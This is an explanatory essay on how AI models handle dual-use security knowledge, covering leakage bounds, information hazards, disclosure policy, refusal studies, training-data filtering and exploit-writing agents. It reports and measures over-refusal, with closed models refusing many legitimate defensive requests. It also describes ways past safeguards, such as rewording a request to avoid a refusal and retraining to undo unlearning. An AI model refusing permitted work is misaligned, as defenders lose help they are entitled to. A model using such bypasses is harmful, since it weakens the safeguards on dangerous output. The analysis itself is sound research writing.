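If the owner wants to know which of four locksmiths can come on Monday, knowing the weak door would not help her, so the second quantity is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the bound is loose enough to allow a useful answer. If she wants to know which door is weak, which is also what the burglar wants to know, the second quantity is zero. Anything she learns beyond ε then has to come from the third quantity, which counts belief that moves to doors other than the weak one. An honest but partial answer can move belief in this way. If the adviser says only that the problem is on the north side, the owner gains ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of which only 0.17 is leakage about the weak door. The rest comes from her stronger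 suspicion of the three sound doors on that side. An answer that names the weak door gives her 2.08 nats, all of it leakage. The hospital technician is in a harder position than the owner because she needs the exact location, and a partial answer like "north" would not be enough.

The theorem measures usefulness by the information a user gains, but a defender may care more about the result. The owner who locks all eight doors as advised learns nothing about which one is weak, but her building is safe. Similarly, the technician might erase the computer and reinstall everything from a clean copy. She could remove the malware without finding out where it was, although she would lose a working day and perhaps the evidence of how it got in. So the bound does not rule out good defensive advice with low leakage, but it suggests that such advice will often be broad and therefore require extra locks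 or time.

All of these guarantees assume that the developer knows which questions are harmful, which answers to them are forbidden, and what adversaries believe before they ask. The researchers knew all of this in their experiments because the questions came with an answer key and they could read the attacking model's probabilities. A developer with millions of users does not have this information. Mistakes about initial beliefs matter a good deal. If the attacker in the worked case started at 0.05 instead of 0.25, the answer would leak 1.85 nats, and a model that answered 14% of the time would leak about 0.26 nats on average, more than two and a half times its limit.

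The developer can avoid this mistake by assuming that the attacker starts out knowing as little as possible. But a correct answer leaks more information to an attacker who knows less, so the model is allowed to give it less often. Glukhov and colleagues therefore make a stronger case that safety and usefulness conflict than they do for any particular limit a developer could set.

### Bostrom's information hazards

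In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. He lists many types, several of which fit defensive explanations, but does not try to say how common or serious each one is.

Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create what Bostrom calls a data hazard. The adviser's letter creates a small one if it names the door. An idea hazard needs no such details. If she writes only that this make of latch fails in cold weather, a capable burglar can work out the rest. Bostrom observes that simply learning that something is possible can sometimes be enough to create a hazard, as with the first nuclear bomb.

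Text that contains only public information can still create an attention hazard, because an attacker has to search many possible ways to do harm for a good one. Anyone walking past the building can see all eight doors, but the burglar learns from the letter which one is worth trying. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. The targeted plan in the table leaks 2.08 nats in this way, even though it mentions only doors the burglar had already seen.

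Defensive texts can also reveal something about whoever wrote or requested them. Bostrom calls this a signaling hazard, and his example is a scholar who avoids an important subject because it attracts cranks. A hospital that publicly asks how to protect a 15-year-old operating system reveals what its computers run.

All of these can lead to what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, in which information makes an enemy stronger. In his example from military research, a country invents a weapon, and its enemy copies the design and later uses the weapon against that country.

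The leakage formula works fairly well for attention hazards, because it measures how belief shifts among possibilities the reader already had in mind. It is less suited to idea hazards. A burglar who had never thought about latches had no initial belief about which latch was weak, and the letter's greatest effect may be to make him start looking for a weak one.

Bostrom warns that secrecy also has risks, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Similarly, a model that answers freely about most components of a system and then abruptly refuses to discuss one may make a curious user more interested in that component.

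### When disclosure helps defenders more

Leakage measures only how much a text helps attackers. Whether to publish it also depends on how much it helps defenders, and experts in different fields have traditionally given opposite advice. Many programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system gets safer when outsiders can examine it. Soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain when each kind of advice is right by sorting cases according to how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

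| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure is clearly right in the open-source case and clearly wrong in the military case. Defensive explanations from AI models often fall into a third case, information sharing, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot and someone has to judge which side it helps more.

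How much secrecy helps a defender depends largely on how many times an attacker can try. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but if he survives or his friends see him fall, they will walk around it next time and may tell others where it is. The owner can recover some of the advantage by digging several pits or moving them between attacks. A hidden camera stays useful longer because an intruder may never learn it was there.

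In the eight-door example, if an alarm limits the burglar to one try, the targeted letter raises his chance of getting in from 1/8 to 1. If he can try every door, he gets in with or without the letter, and having it saves him three and a half tries on average. The leakage is 2.08 nats in both cases, but the adviser has much less reason to keep the letter secret in the second.

Swire argues that much of computer security resembles the second case. Attackers can probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption repeatedly at low cost, and share what they find. Zhuo and colleagues predict that AI agents will make attempts almost free. If they are right, the same would become true of unusual systems that few people now bother to attack, and hiding a flaw in such a system would protect it for less time.

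The security specialist Dave Aitel thought Swire had not gone far enough. In an exchange on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Aitel (2004) argued that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs. Swire replied that an attacker cannot do this if the program runs on someone else's system and he lacks continuous access to it. The same distinction applies to AI models. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can count an attacker's queries and cut off his access, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can query it as many times as they like.

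Swire rates the factors in his model only as high or low. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. A post on the security blog Shostack + Friends praised the paper but argued that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. Developers who want to limit leakage face much the same difficulty, because they must know what an attacker believes before and after reading an answer.

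Disclosure also affects how quickly defenders act. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws makes attacks spread faster, but according to a summary published by LSE, the attacks also end sooner and their total volume is about the same. The balance may since have shifted towards attackers. PentesterLab (2026), a blog from a security training company, reports that AI has made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into a working exploit.

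According to Swire, secrecy suits an army because it can reliably identify its own defenders and order them to improve their defences. Disclosure helps more when a system has many outside users and nobody can inform the friendly ones without also informing attackers, or make them act. A company that sells software to thousands of hospitals is in that position, and so is a developer whose chatbot is open to everyone. Verified access would let the developer reach defenders alone, which strengthens the case for telling them more than it tells the public. The developer still could not order them to fix anything, and a small clinic that never applied for access would get only the public version.

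## Experiments: what defenders lose when models refuse or do not know

An AI model can fail a defender by refusing to share what it knows or by lacking the knowledge. The hospital technician may get around a refusal by rewording her question, but a model that lacks the knowledge can help her only if she supplies the missing facts. Researchers study refusals by sending models legitimate requests and counting how many they turn down. To study missing knowledge, they keep information out of a model by curating its training data, or remove it by unlearning, and then test what the model can still do.

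### Refusals in a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems while professional hackers attack them. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI analysed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models in this competition. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all from 2024. Every student had permission to defend the systems, so the researchers counted all 291 refusals as mistakes.

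| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
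| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

"Attack vocabulary" means any of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". A claim of authorisation is a phrase such as "blue team", the usual name for the defenders in an exercise. System hardening means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack.

Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests with attack vocabulary, but the published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any, and that the models refused fewer than 40 of these. The other 250 or so refusals had some other cause. The comparison also can't show that the words caused the higher refusal rate. The requests without attack words were other requests that students had written, though Campbell and colleagues describe them as equivalent in meaning, and a student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something riskier.

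The evidence on claims of authorisation is better, because the researchers also changed the requests. They had a language model remove the claims and keep the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One student had asked for a program that would try default passwords on a network's web applications, for a competition try-out. Llama refused, but it gave a full answer when the request mentioned a "challenge" instead. (This request is defensive only because of who sent it and why, since the program itself is a tool for attackers.)

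The fall to 13.7% amounts to only about ten requests, because roughly one request in twenty contained a claim of authorisation. Part of the fall may also be chance. The paper's appendix describes rewording requests that the models had refused, but a model's responses vary between attempts, so it would probably have answered some of them on a second try without rewording. The researchers would have had to resend the original requests to find out how many. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests containing both a claim and an attack word, but their other figures imply that there were only about ten of these.

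If the effect is real, Campbell and colleagues suggest it may arise because a claim of authorisation marks the request as sensitive, or because models have learned to distrust such claims after attackers used them in jailbreaks. If attackers claim authorisation more often than defenders do, a claim is evidence that the sender is an attacker, and a model that can't check it has reason to be more careful. The study can't establish whether attackers make such claims more often, because its sample contains no attackers.

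For the same reason, it measures only one of the two errors. Claude refused three times as often as Llama, but it might also have refused more attackers. The study also does not show how much the refusals set the students back. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score but do not report a result, so a typical refusal may have lost a team points or only the minute it took to rephrase the question. They expect refusals to do more harm when autonomous agents defend a network, because an agent may not be able to rephrase its request and may leave the job undone without telling anyone.

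### How the refusals were counted and explained

Campbell and colleagues used a program that searched each response for phrases such as "I can't help", "violates safety guidelines", "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", and counted any match as a refusal. Good security advice often contains the last two phrases. For example, an answer that told a student how to block "potentially malicious" traffic would have counted as a refusal. This may partly explain the high refusal rate for system hardening.

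Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had marked 100 of them as refusals and the researchers marked 70. They disagreed with the program on 40 responses, so it must have marked 35 wrongly and missed 5. The true refusal rates may be higher than the published ones, although the paper concludes that those are upper bounds. The program had marked half of the checked responses but only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample evidently contained extra marked responses. If the researchers drew 100 at random from the marked responses and 100 from the rest, then about 190 of the 291 marked responses were real refusals, and the program missed about 5% of the other 2,099, or roughly 105. The total would be about 295, close to the published 291. The estimate of missed refusals rests on only five responses, so the true total could be well above or below 295. Comparisons between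 tasks are less reliable than the total, because an answer about malware is more likely to contain the word "malicious" than an answer about log files.

The paper also counts vague help as refusal in its 12.2% figure. Campbell (2026) contradicts this in a summary on Scale AI's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, which describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that counting vague answers would raise the figure. Campbell also reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage that was already happening.

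To find out what the refused requests had in common, the researchers turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then trained a program to predict from the embedding whether a model had refused. They scored its predictions by AUC, the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions from the embeddings scored 0.827, while predictions from attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together scored only 0.572. Refused requests also tended to be similar to one another. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused request had also been refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered request.

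Campbell and colleagues conclude that models react to a request's overall resemblance to harmful requests rather than to particular words. This is plausible, but the low score for vocabulary is weak evidence for it. About 19 requests in 20 contained no attack word, so a program that checks only for those words cannot tell these requests apart, however strongly a model reacts to the words when they appear. Embeddings also reflect a text's words as well as its general meaning. Because the program learned to predict what the phrase search had marked, some of the grouping may also come from topics on which helpful answers tend to include the phrases.

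### False-refusal tests before and since

Two years earlier, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, 2024) had proposed measuring this kind of mistake with a false refusal rate. This is the percentage of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for harmful ones. The researchers wrote innocent requests that sound suspicious and used them alongside an existing set of requests for help with cyberattacks, so that they could observe both false refusals and compliance with harmful requests. They found only a small trade-off, as many models answered the innocent requests and still refused most of the harmful ones. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), the developers of some later test sets adopted the idea of measuring safety and usefulness together.

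Most of the models that Bhatt and colleagues tested could not fully solve even small exploitation exercises, so developers had less to fear from letting them answer. Models of 2026 are much more capable, and *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) found much more refusal. It tested ten models as agents on 430 tasks, each involving a program with a known flaw. For each task, the model was asked separately to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept, and to write an exploit. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, such as a file that makes the program crash. Defenders use it to confirm a report and to check that a patch works.

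Some proofs of concept are almost exploits already, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 according to how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack. The main analysis treats all explanations, along with proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, as safe, which makes 587 requests safe and 703 risky. Any two experts agreed about 82% of the time on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky. To check the ratings, the researchers also asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a proof of concept to start from. With one rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. Proofs of concept helped substantially only when they were rated 3 or 4, which supports drawing the line between 2 and 3.

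Seven of the ten models were closed and three were open-weight. Five of the closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts considered low-risk, so none of them could have accepted more than 73% of the safe requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to that limit, refusing only 5 of the 430 requests for an explanation. If every proof of concept were considered too risky, those 5 refusals would be its only errors.

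Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the fewest safe requests, 37.6%, and refused almost half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. It correctly completed 78% of the safe requests it accepted. In nearly all of its refusals, however, a safety classifier had passed the request to an older model, Opus 5, and the researchers stopped the test there. A real user might still have received a good answer from Opus 5.

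The other two closed models accepted some risky requests and were poor at telling them from safe ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused low-risk proofs of concept more often (93%) than high-risk ones (76%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the low-risk ones and 13% of the high-risk ones.

Safety classifiers and similar controls run by the providers accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Campbell and colleagues recommend training models further to judge a user's intent, but this would not help a defender if a separate classifier blocks her request. GPT-6 Astra had almost no chance to judge intent, because 863 of its 865 refusals were immediate. Some older models were blocked late in their work. GPT-5.6 Terra had processed an average of about 367,000 tokens (words or parts of words) when it stopped. In 12 cases, Terra or Opus 4.8 saved a working proof of concept or exploit before the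 refusal, so an attacker with access to the agent's files could have kept it.

Saebo and colleagues also tested claims about the user on 50 of the tasks, adding a few sentences that presented the user as a student, a security engineer, a hired tester or someone running a benchmark. The claims backfired with Opus 5.5, as they seem to have done in the student competition. The model accepted 53.4% of safe requests without a claim and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive. It refused 54.5% of risky requests without a claim but only 20.8% when the user mentioned a lab assignment, a claim an attacker could easily make too. Claims made little difference to the other three models in this test. Developers therefore have good reason to check who users are outside the conversation, as in verified access.

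Each of the three open-weight models refused at most 10 of the 1,290 requests. On the tasks where the researchers could check the results, these models completed 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. If a closed model refuses a request, an attacker can switch to one of these models with little loss, and so can a defender who has the hardware and her employer's permission.

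Saebo and colleagues made each request only once and give no margins of error. They used ordinary access, so their results don't show what a verified defender would get. The difference between 12.2% in the student competition and 28% to 62% here isn't evidence of a trend, because the students asked all kinds of questions about their own networks, while the later test consisted entirely of requests to find or demonstrate flaws.

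### Removing knowledge from the training data

These refusals don't show that a model lacks the knowledge a defender needs. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of missing knowledge by training models from scratch on text from which they had removed hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

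The researchers listed terms common in papers on hazardous biology. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final stage, and removed only 5% of that stage's documents.

The researchers then tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the set of stand-in questions that Glukhov and colleagues also used. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their general abilities. The researchers also acted as attackers, training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas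 earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred.

Filtering may also have removed knowledge that defenders need. The general tests included high-school and college biology, but O'Brien and colleagues left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a hospital preparing for an outbreak needs virology, and the general tests could not show whether the model had lost it. The list of terms included "pathogen", so the strict filter could have removed a guide to infection control as well as a paper on making a virus more dangerous. The researchers count the lower score on the hazardous questions as a success, but it is also a loss to any defender who needs to ask one of them.

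In a similar experiment at Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which it had beaten guessing. They found no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects most at risk from an overly aggressive filter. But the unfiltered model did so poorly on the hazardous questions that the result is weak evidence about more capable models.

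The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose the right documents. One classifier had done best in a preliminary test on documents written by AI models. When the researchers added it to the filter as a second check, the hazardous score rose slightly above the unfiltered model's. They suspect the real training documents were too different from the AI-written ones.

A filter can also remove individual tokens and leave the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this by filtering out medical knowledge. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters would need about 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine as well as an unfiltered one. The effect grew with model size. If this continues in much larger models, filtering will become a stronger protection, but mistakes about what to filter will also harm defenders more.

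All of these experiments concern biology, chemistry or medicine, and cybersecurity may be harder to filter. Since Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general training, removing every document about exploits from the training data might leave much of that skill in place. The same problem could affect GRAM, Anthropic's method for switching off dual-use knowledge in a model. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them, and it has not tested GRAM on a model as large as its most capable ones.

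Defenders may not know whether their own model's training data was filtered. OpenAI has said that it removed some hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in an interview with Fortune (2025) that AI companies reveal very little about such work. When a model refuses, the technician at least knows to look elsewhere, but a model with a gap in its knowledge may give her a confident wrong answer.

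### Supplying the missing knowledge

A defender often has the relevant facts, in an advisory or a scientific paper, and wants help using them. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use such material. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

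They compared this with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text while processing other text as before. Models trained this way did badly on the questions even when the abstract contained the answer.

Suppose the technician pastes an advisory about the malware into her request. If the developer had filtered such knowledge out of the training data, the model could probably still explain the advisory to her, but if the developer had used circuit breaking, she might get nonsense. An attacker who has found a hazardous paper could get the same help from a filtered model, and circuit breaking blocks this route to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a library of dual-use documents for trusted users only.

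Their test probably overstates how much supplied text would help a defender. They designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract, so a model only had to find the answer in a short passage. The technician would need the model to combine the advisory with her log files and work out what happened on a particular computer. A model without the background knowledge might fail at that even with the right document.

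Further training can also reverse unlearning. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own paperwork could undo the protection by accident. Filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge in this way, but no protection survived an attacker who both trained the model further on hazardous text and supplied the relevant abstract. Glukhov and colleagues' attack on an unlearned model had already shown that a user can sometimes recover information without retraining.

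O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on falsified biology, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The failure is good for defenders, because a model that had learned false biology would have passed it on to them too.

### Hostile text and fictional villains

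Defenders also need models that understand how hostile people write and behave. A model may learn one part of this better if its training data include some unpleasant text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of ordinary web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%.

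Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic statements. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal activity. On average, these were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none.

The added 4chan text made the models more abusive, but it also made the abuse easier to suppress. The researchers suppressed it with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept while the model writes. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, weak steering lowered the score from 41.4 to 36.3 for the model with no 4chan text, and from 49.5 to 16.3 for the model with 10%. Larger shares were less effective. Strong steering brought the 10% model down to 2.6 but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

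This seems to conflict with the case for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because abusiveness is a general tendency, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text and may need examples to recognise and avoid. A fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, so removing them can remove the fact. If this is right, a developer could filter out laboratory methods but keep extortion letters and scam emails, which would help a model to recognise new ones. The proposal fits the existing results, but nobody designed those experiments to test it. They also provide little evidence about real attackers, because the toxic statements were mostly insults about groups of people, and a competent attacker who writes to a hospital's staff will probably be polite.

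Role-play comes closer to what a defender needs when she asks a model what an attacker would do. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 model versions to play fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. An AI judge deducted points for anything out of character.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
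| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Scores fell most between good characters with flaws and egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Among the villains, the models did worst with traits such as hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. They often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats, whereas the open-weight model GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Letting models reason before they answered did not help, and the average score for villains fell slightly, from 2.59 to 2.57.

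Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. The pattern of weak traits fits that explanation, and Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked only 10th to 16th at playing villains. But the researchers did not compare any model before and after its safety training, and the two lowest-ranked models were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which the paper does not single out as strongly safety-trained. Villains also made up only 2.6% of the characters in the story collection the researchers used. If they are as rare in training data, models may have had less practice at writing them. The AI judge may also have difficulty with villains.

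Defenders would have reason to worry if models had the same trouble with real attackers. The hospital's most likely attacker wants a ransom, which makes him an egoist, and he may get in by pretending to be from the IT department. A model that plays him in a staff training exercise might write a crude threat where he would write a friendly reminder about passwords, so the staff would practise spotting the wrong kind of email.

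A model that plays a deceiver badly may still be good at predicting one. The technician needs a correct guess about where the attacker will go next, not convincing dialogue, and she can ask for that guess without having the model play the attacker. The open-weight models that wrote working exploits for Saebo and colleagues clearly understood the technical side of an attack. Neither the toxic-text experiment nor the villain experiment tested prediction directly. A direct test could, for example, give a model the first half of the record of a real break-in and ask what the intruder did next.

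## Experiments: what advisories, patches and refusals tell an attacker

The leakage formula measures how much a text changes a reader's belief. In software security, researchers can measure something closer to harm. They vary how much information an attacking system gets about a flaw and count how often it breaks in. Most of that information comes from texts written for defenders, such as advisories, patches and entries in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a public list that gives each disclosed flaw a number, a short description and links to any advisories and fixes.

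### Early results

A patch can reveal a flaw even without an advisory, because anyone who compares the old program with the new one can see what changed. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues described a system that compared the old and patched versions of five Microsoft programs and automatically produced exploits for all five. This shows that the method can work, but not how often it would. They warned that because Windows Update delivered patches to customers over a long period, an attacker who got a patch early could use it against customers who were still waiting.

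In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 against 15 publicly known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it.

With so few flaws, both rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 60% to 98%, and for the second from almost zero to 32%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The security researcher Chris Rohlf raised a more serious objection. Public exploits already existed for many of the flaws, and the agent could search the web, so it may have found exploits instead of writing them. If so, the descriptions may mainly have helped the agent search. That would still matter to a defender, but the danger would come more from the published exploits than from the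 descriptions.

### What a full set of public documents is worth

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, worked on a much larger scale. Given a CVE number, their system, CVE-GENIE, downloads the vulnerable version of the software and collects the vulnerability's description, the type of weakness, the patch and any advisory. AI agents then rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit, and write a test to check that the exploit works.

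The researchers ran CVE-GENIE on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, and it succeeded with 428 of them, or 51%. The average cost was $2.77 per flaw. If failures cost as much as successes, each success cost about $5.44. In an earlier project, 43 people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws in Linux, or almost ten hours per flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database tracked more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, so at CVE-GENIE's average cost someone could try it on all of them for about $111,000. It would fail on many, and the user would have to supply the code for closed-source software.

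Ullah and colleagues count a success when the system reliably triggers the flaw, so the 51% includes proofs of concept and is not the share of flaws that an attacker could use. In their main worked example, the flaw only makes a program crash. The system also writes its own tests of success, although other agents criticise the work at several stages.

The total also doesn't show what each document contributed. In the worked example, the advisory already contained a proof of concept, and the patch helped to explain the cause. When an advisory has no proof of concept, an agent outlines what an exploit might involve, and the system relies more on the patch and the source code. In the earlier Linux project, missing information in a CVE entry lowered the success rate by up to 44%, which gives some idea of how much the documents matter. But people did that work, and agents that can read a whole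 codebase with little effort may depend less on a complete entry.

But information alone was not enough. When Ullah and colleagues gave the whole job to a single model, OpenAI's o3, it failed on every flaw. They succeeded by dividing the job among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools.

### What a location adds

In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) controlled the information more closely. AXE is a system for software maintainers, who receive more reports of flaws than they can check and need to know which flaws an attacker could use. The experiments used CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, disclosed during a six-week period in 2024. Automatic checks, such as looking for changes in the application's database, determined whether each attack had worked.

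| Attacking system | Information it received | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Existing agents | The running application | 10% |
| One new agent | The same, plus source code, type of weakness and location of the flaw | 17.5% |
| AXE, with separate parts for planning, reading code and attacking | The same as the new agent | 30% |

The success rate rose from 10% to 17.5% with the added information, but the difference is only three flaws and could easily be chance. The agents in the first two rows are also built differently. The test adds the source code together with the type and location of the flaw. An attacker already has the source code for open-source software, so only the type and location would count as leakage from an advisory.

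The larger step, from 17.5% to 30%, came from organising the work better with the same information. This makes it harder to decide how much to put in an advisory. A company may judge its advisory too vague for present attackers to use, and then someone builds a better agent while many customers still have the old software.

AXE did not receive the text of any advisory, and its failures suggest that the text would have helped. Most of the failures came from misunderstanding the weakness or missing a condition the attack required. An advisory often explains one or both, because administrators need that information to judge whether their systems are at risk.

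Sajadi and colleagues worked out the locations by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits, so AXE started with better location information than a real report might give. They also tested it on imprecise warnings from Semgrep, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns. AXE confirmed a known flaw from several of these warnings. From another, it produced a working exploit for an undisclosed flaw that the maintainers had already fixed in the latest version without publishing an advisory. The lack of an advisory did not stop a scanner and an agent from finding the flaw, and it left users of the old version with no particular reason to update. This is one case, but silent fixes are common in open-source software, where a CVE entry may appear weeks or months after the fix, or never.

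These systems can't be reliably ranked by their headline rates of 87%, 51% and 30%. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that their evaluation methods are often impossible to compare. It also notes that success doesn't show whether an agent used its evidence properly. An agent that succeeds with an advisory might have succeeded without it, so the useful figure is the difference in success rate with and without the advisory in the same experiment.

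### What the attacker could find anyway

A description helps an attacker only with flaws that he would not have found for himself. Suppose a model can exploit a share *e* of flaws once it knows about them, and can find a share *f* of them unaided. Without descriptions it exploits *fe* of the flaws, and with descriptions it exploits *e*. The descriptions therefore add

*e*(1 − *f*),

assuming that flaws that are easy to find are no easier to exploit than the rest. For the GPT-4 agent, *e* was 0.87 and *f* was about 0.08, so the descriptions added 0.80. A weaker model with an *e* of 0.05 could never gain more than 0.05 from them. A very strong model with an *e* of 0.95 and an *f* of 0.7 would gain about 0.29. On these assumptions, an advisory gives most to an attacker whose model is good at writing exploits but poor at finding flaws.

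Models of 2026 have improved at both. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a bug that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It also turned a set of flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, whereas Anthropic's previous flagship model produced two. Those figures suggest a very large rise in *e*, but they count attacks rather than flaws, so they can't be converted into a success rate. They also don't show how much a published description would have helped, because Mythos Preview had found the flaws itself. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* also criticizes the lack of public information about how often the model reported flaws in sound code. Such false reports would waste an attacker's time as well as a defender's.

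The web infrastructure company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview and several other models on its own code. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the other models found a fair number of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, but often described a flaw well and then stopped without showing that anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. On this account, *f* was already fairly high in the older models, and the newer one mainly raised *e*.

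An advisory is also more useful to an attacker who can combine flaws. A software company may be right that a flaw is minor on its own, and a hospital with limited staff will sensibly put off fixing it. But if an attacker's model can combine that flaw with two others, which the hospital may not know exist, the flaw is more useful to the attacker than its severity rating suggests.

Cloudflare gave the models its own source code, which an outside attacker may not have. Finding a flaw is usually harder without the code, so *f* will be lower for closed-source software and a detailed advisory will reveal more. With open-source software, an advisory still saves attackers some searching, even if their model would have found the flaw eventually.

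### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a particular computer. An attacker can use what an advisory or patch reveals against that computer mainly during the gap, because neither text is public before the fix comes out and the flaw is gone once the fix is installed. The gap never ends for computers that never receive the fix, such as old hospital equipment that the maker no longer supports. Other products may contain a copy of the same faulty code and need their own fixes. Installing the patch also does not remove an attacker who got in earlier, so the hospital technician may still find malware on a fully updated computer.

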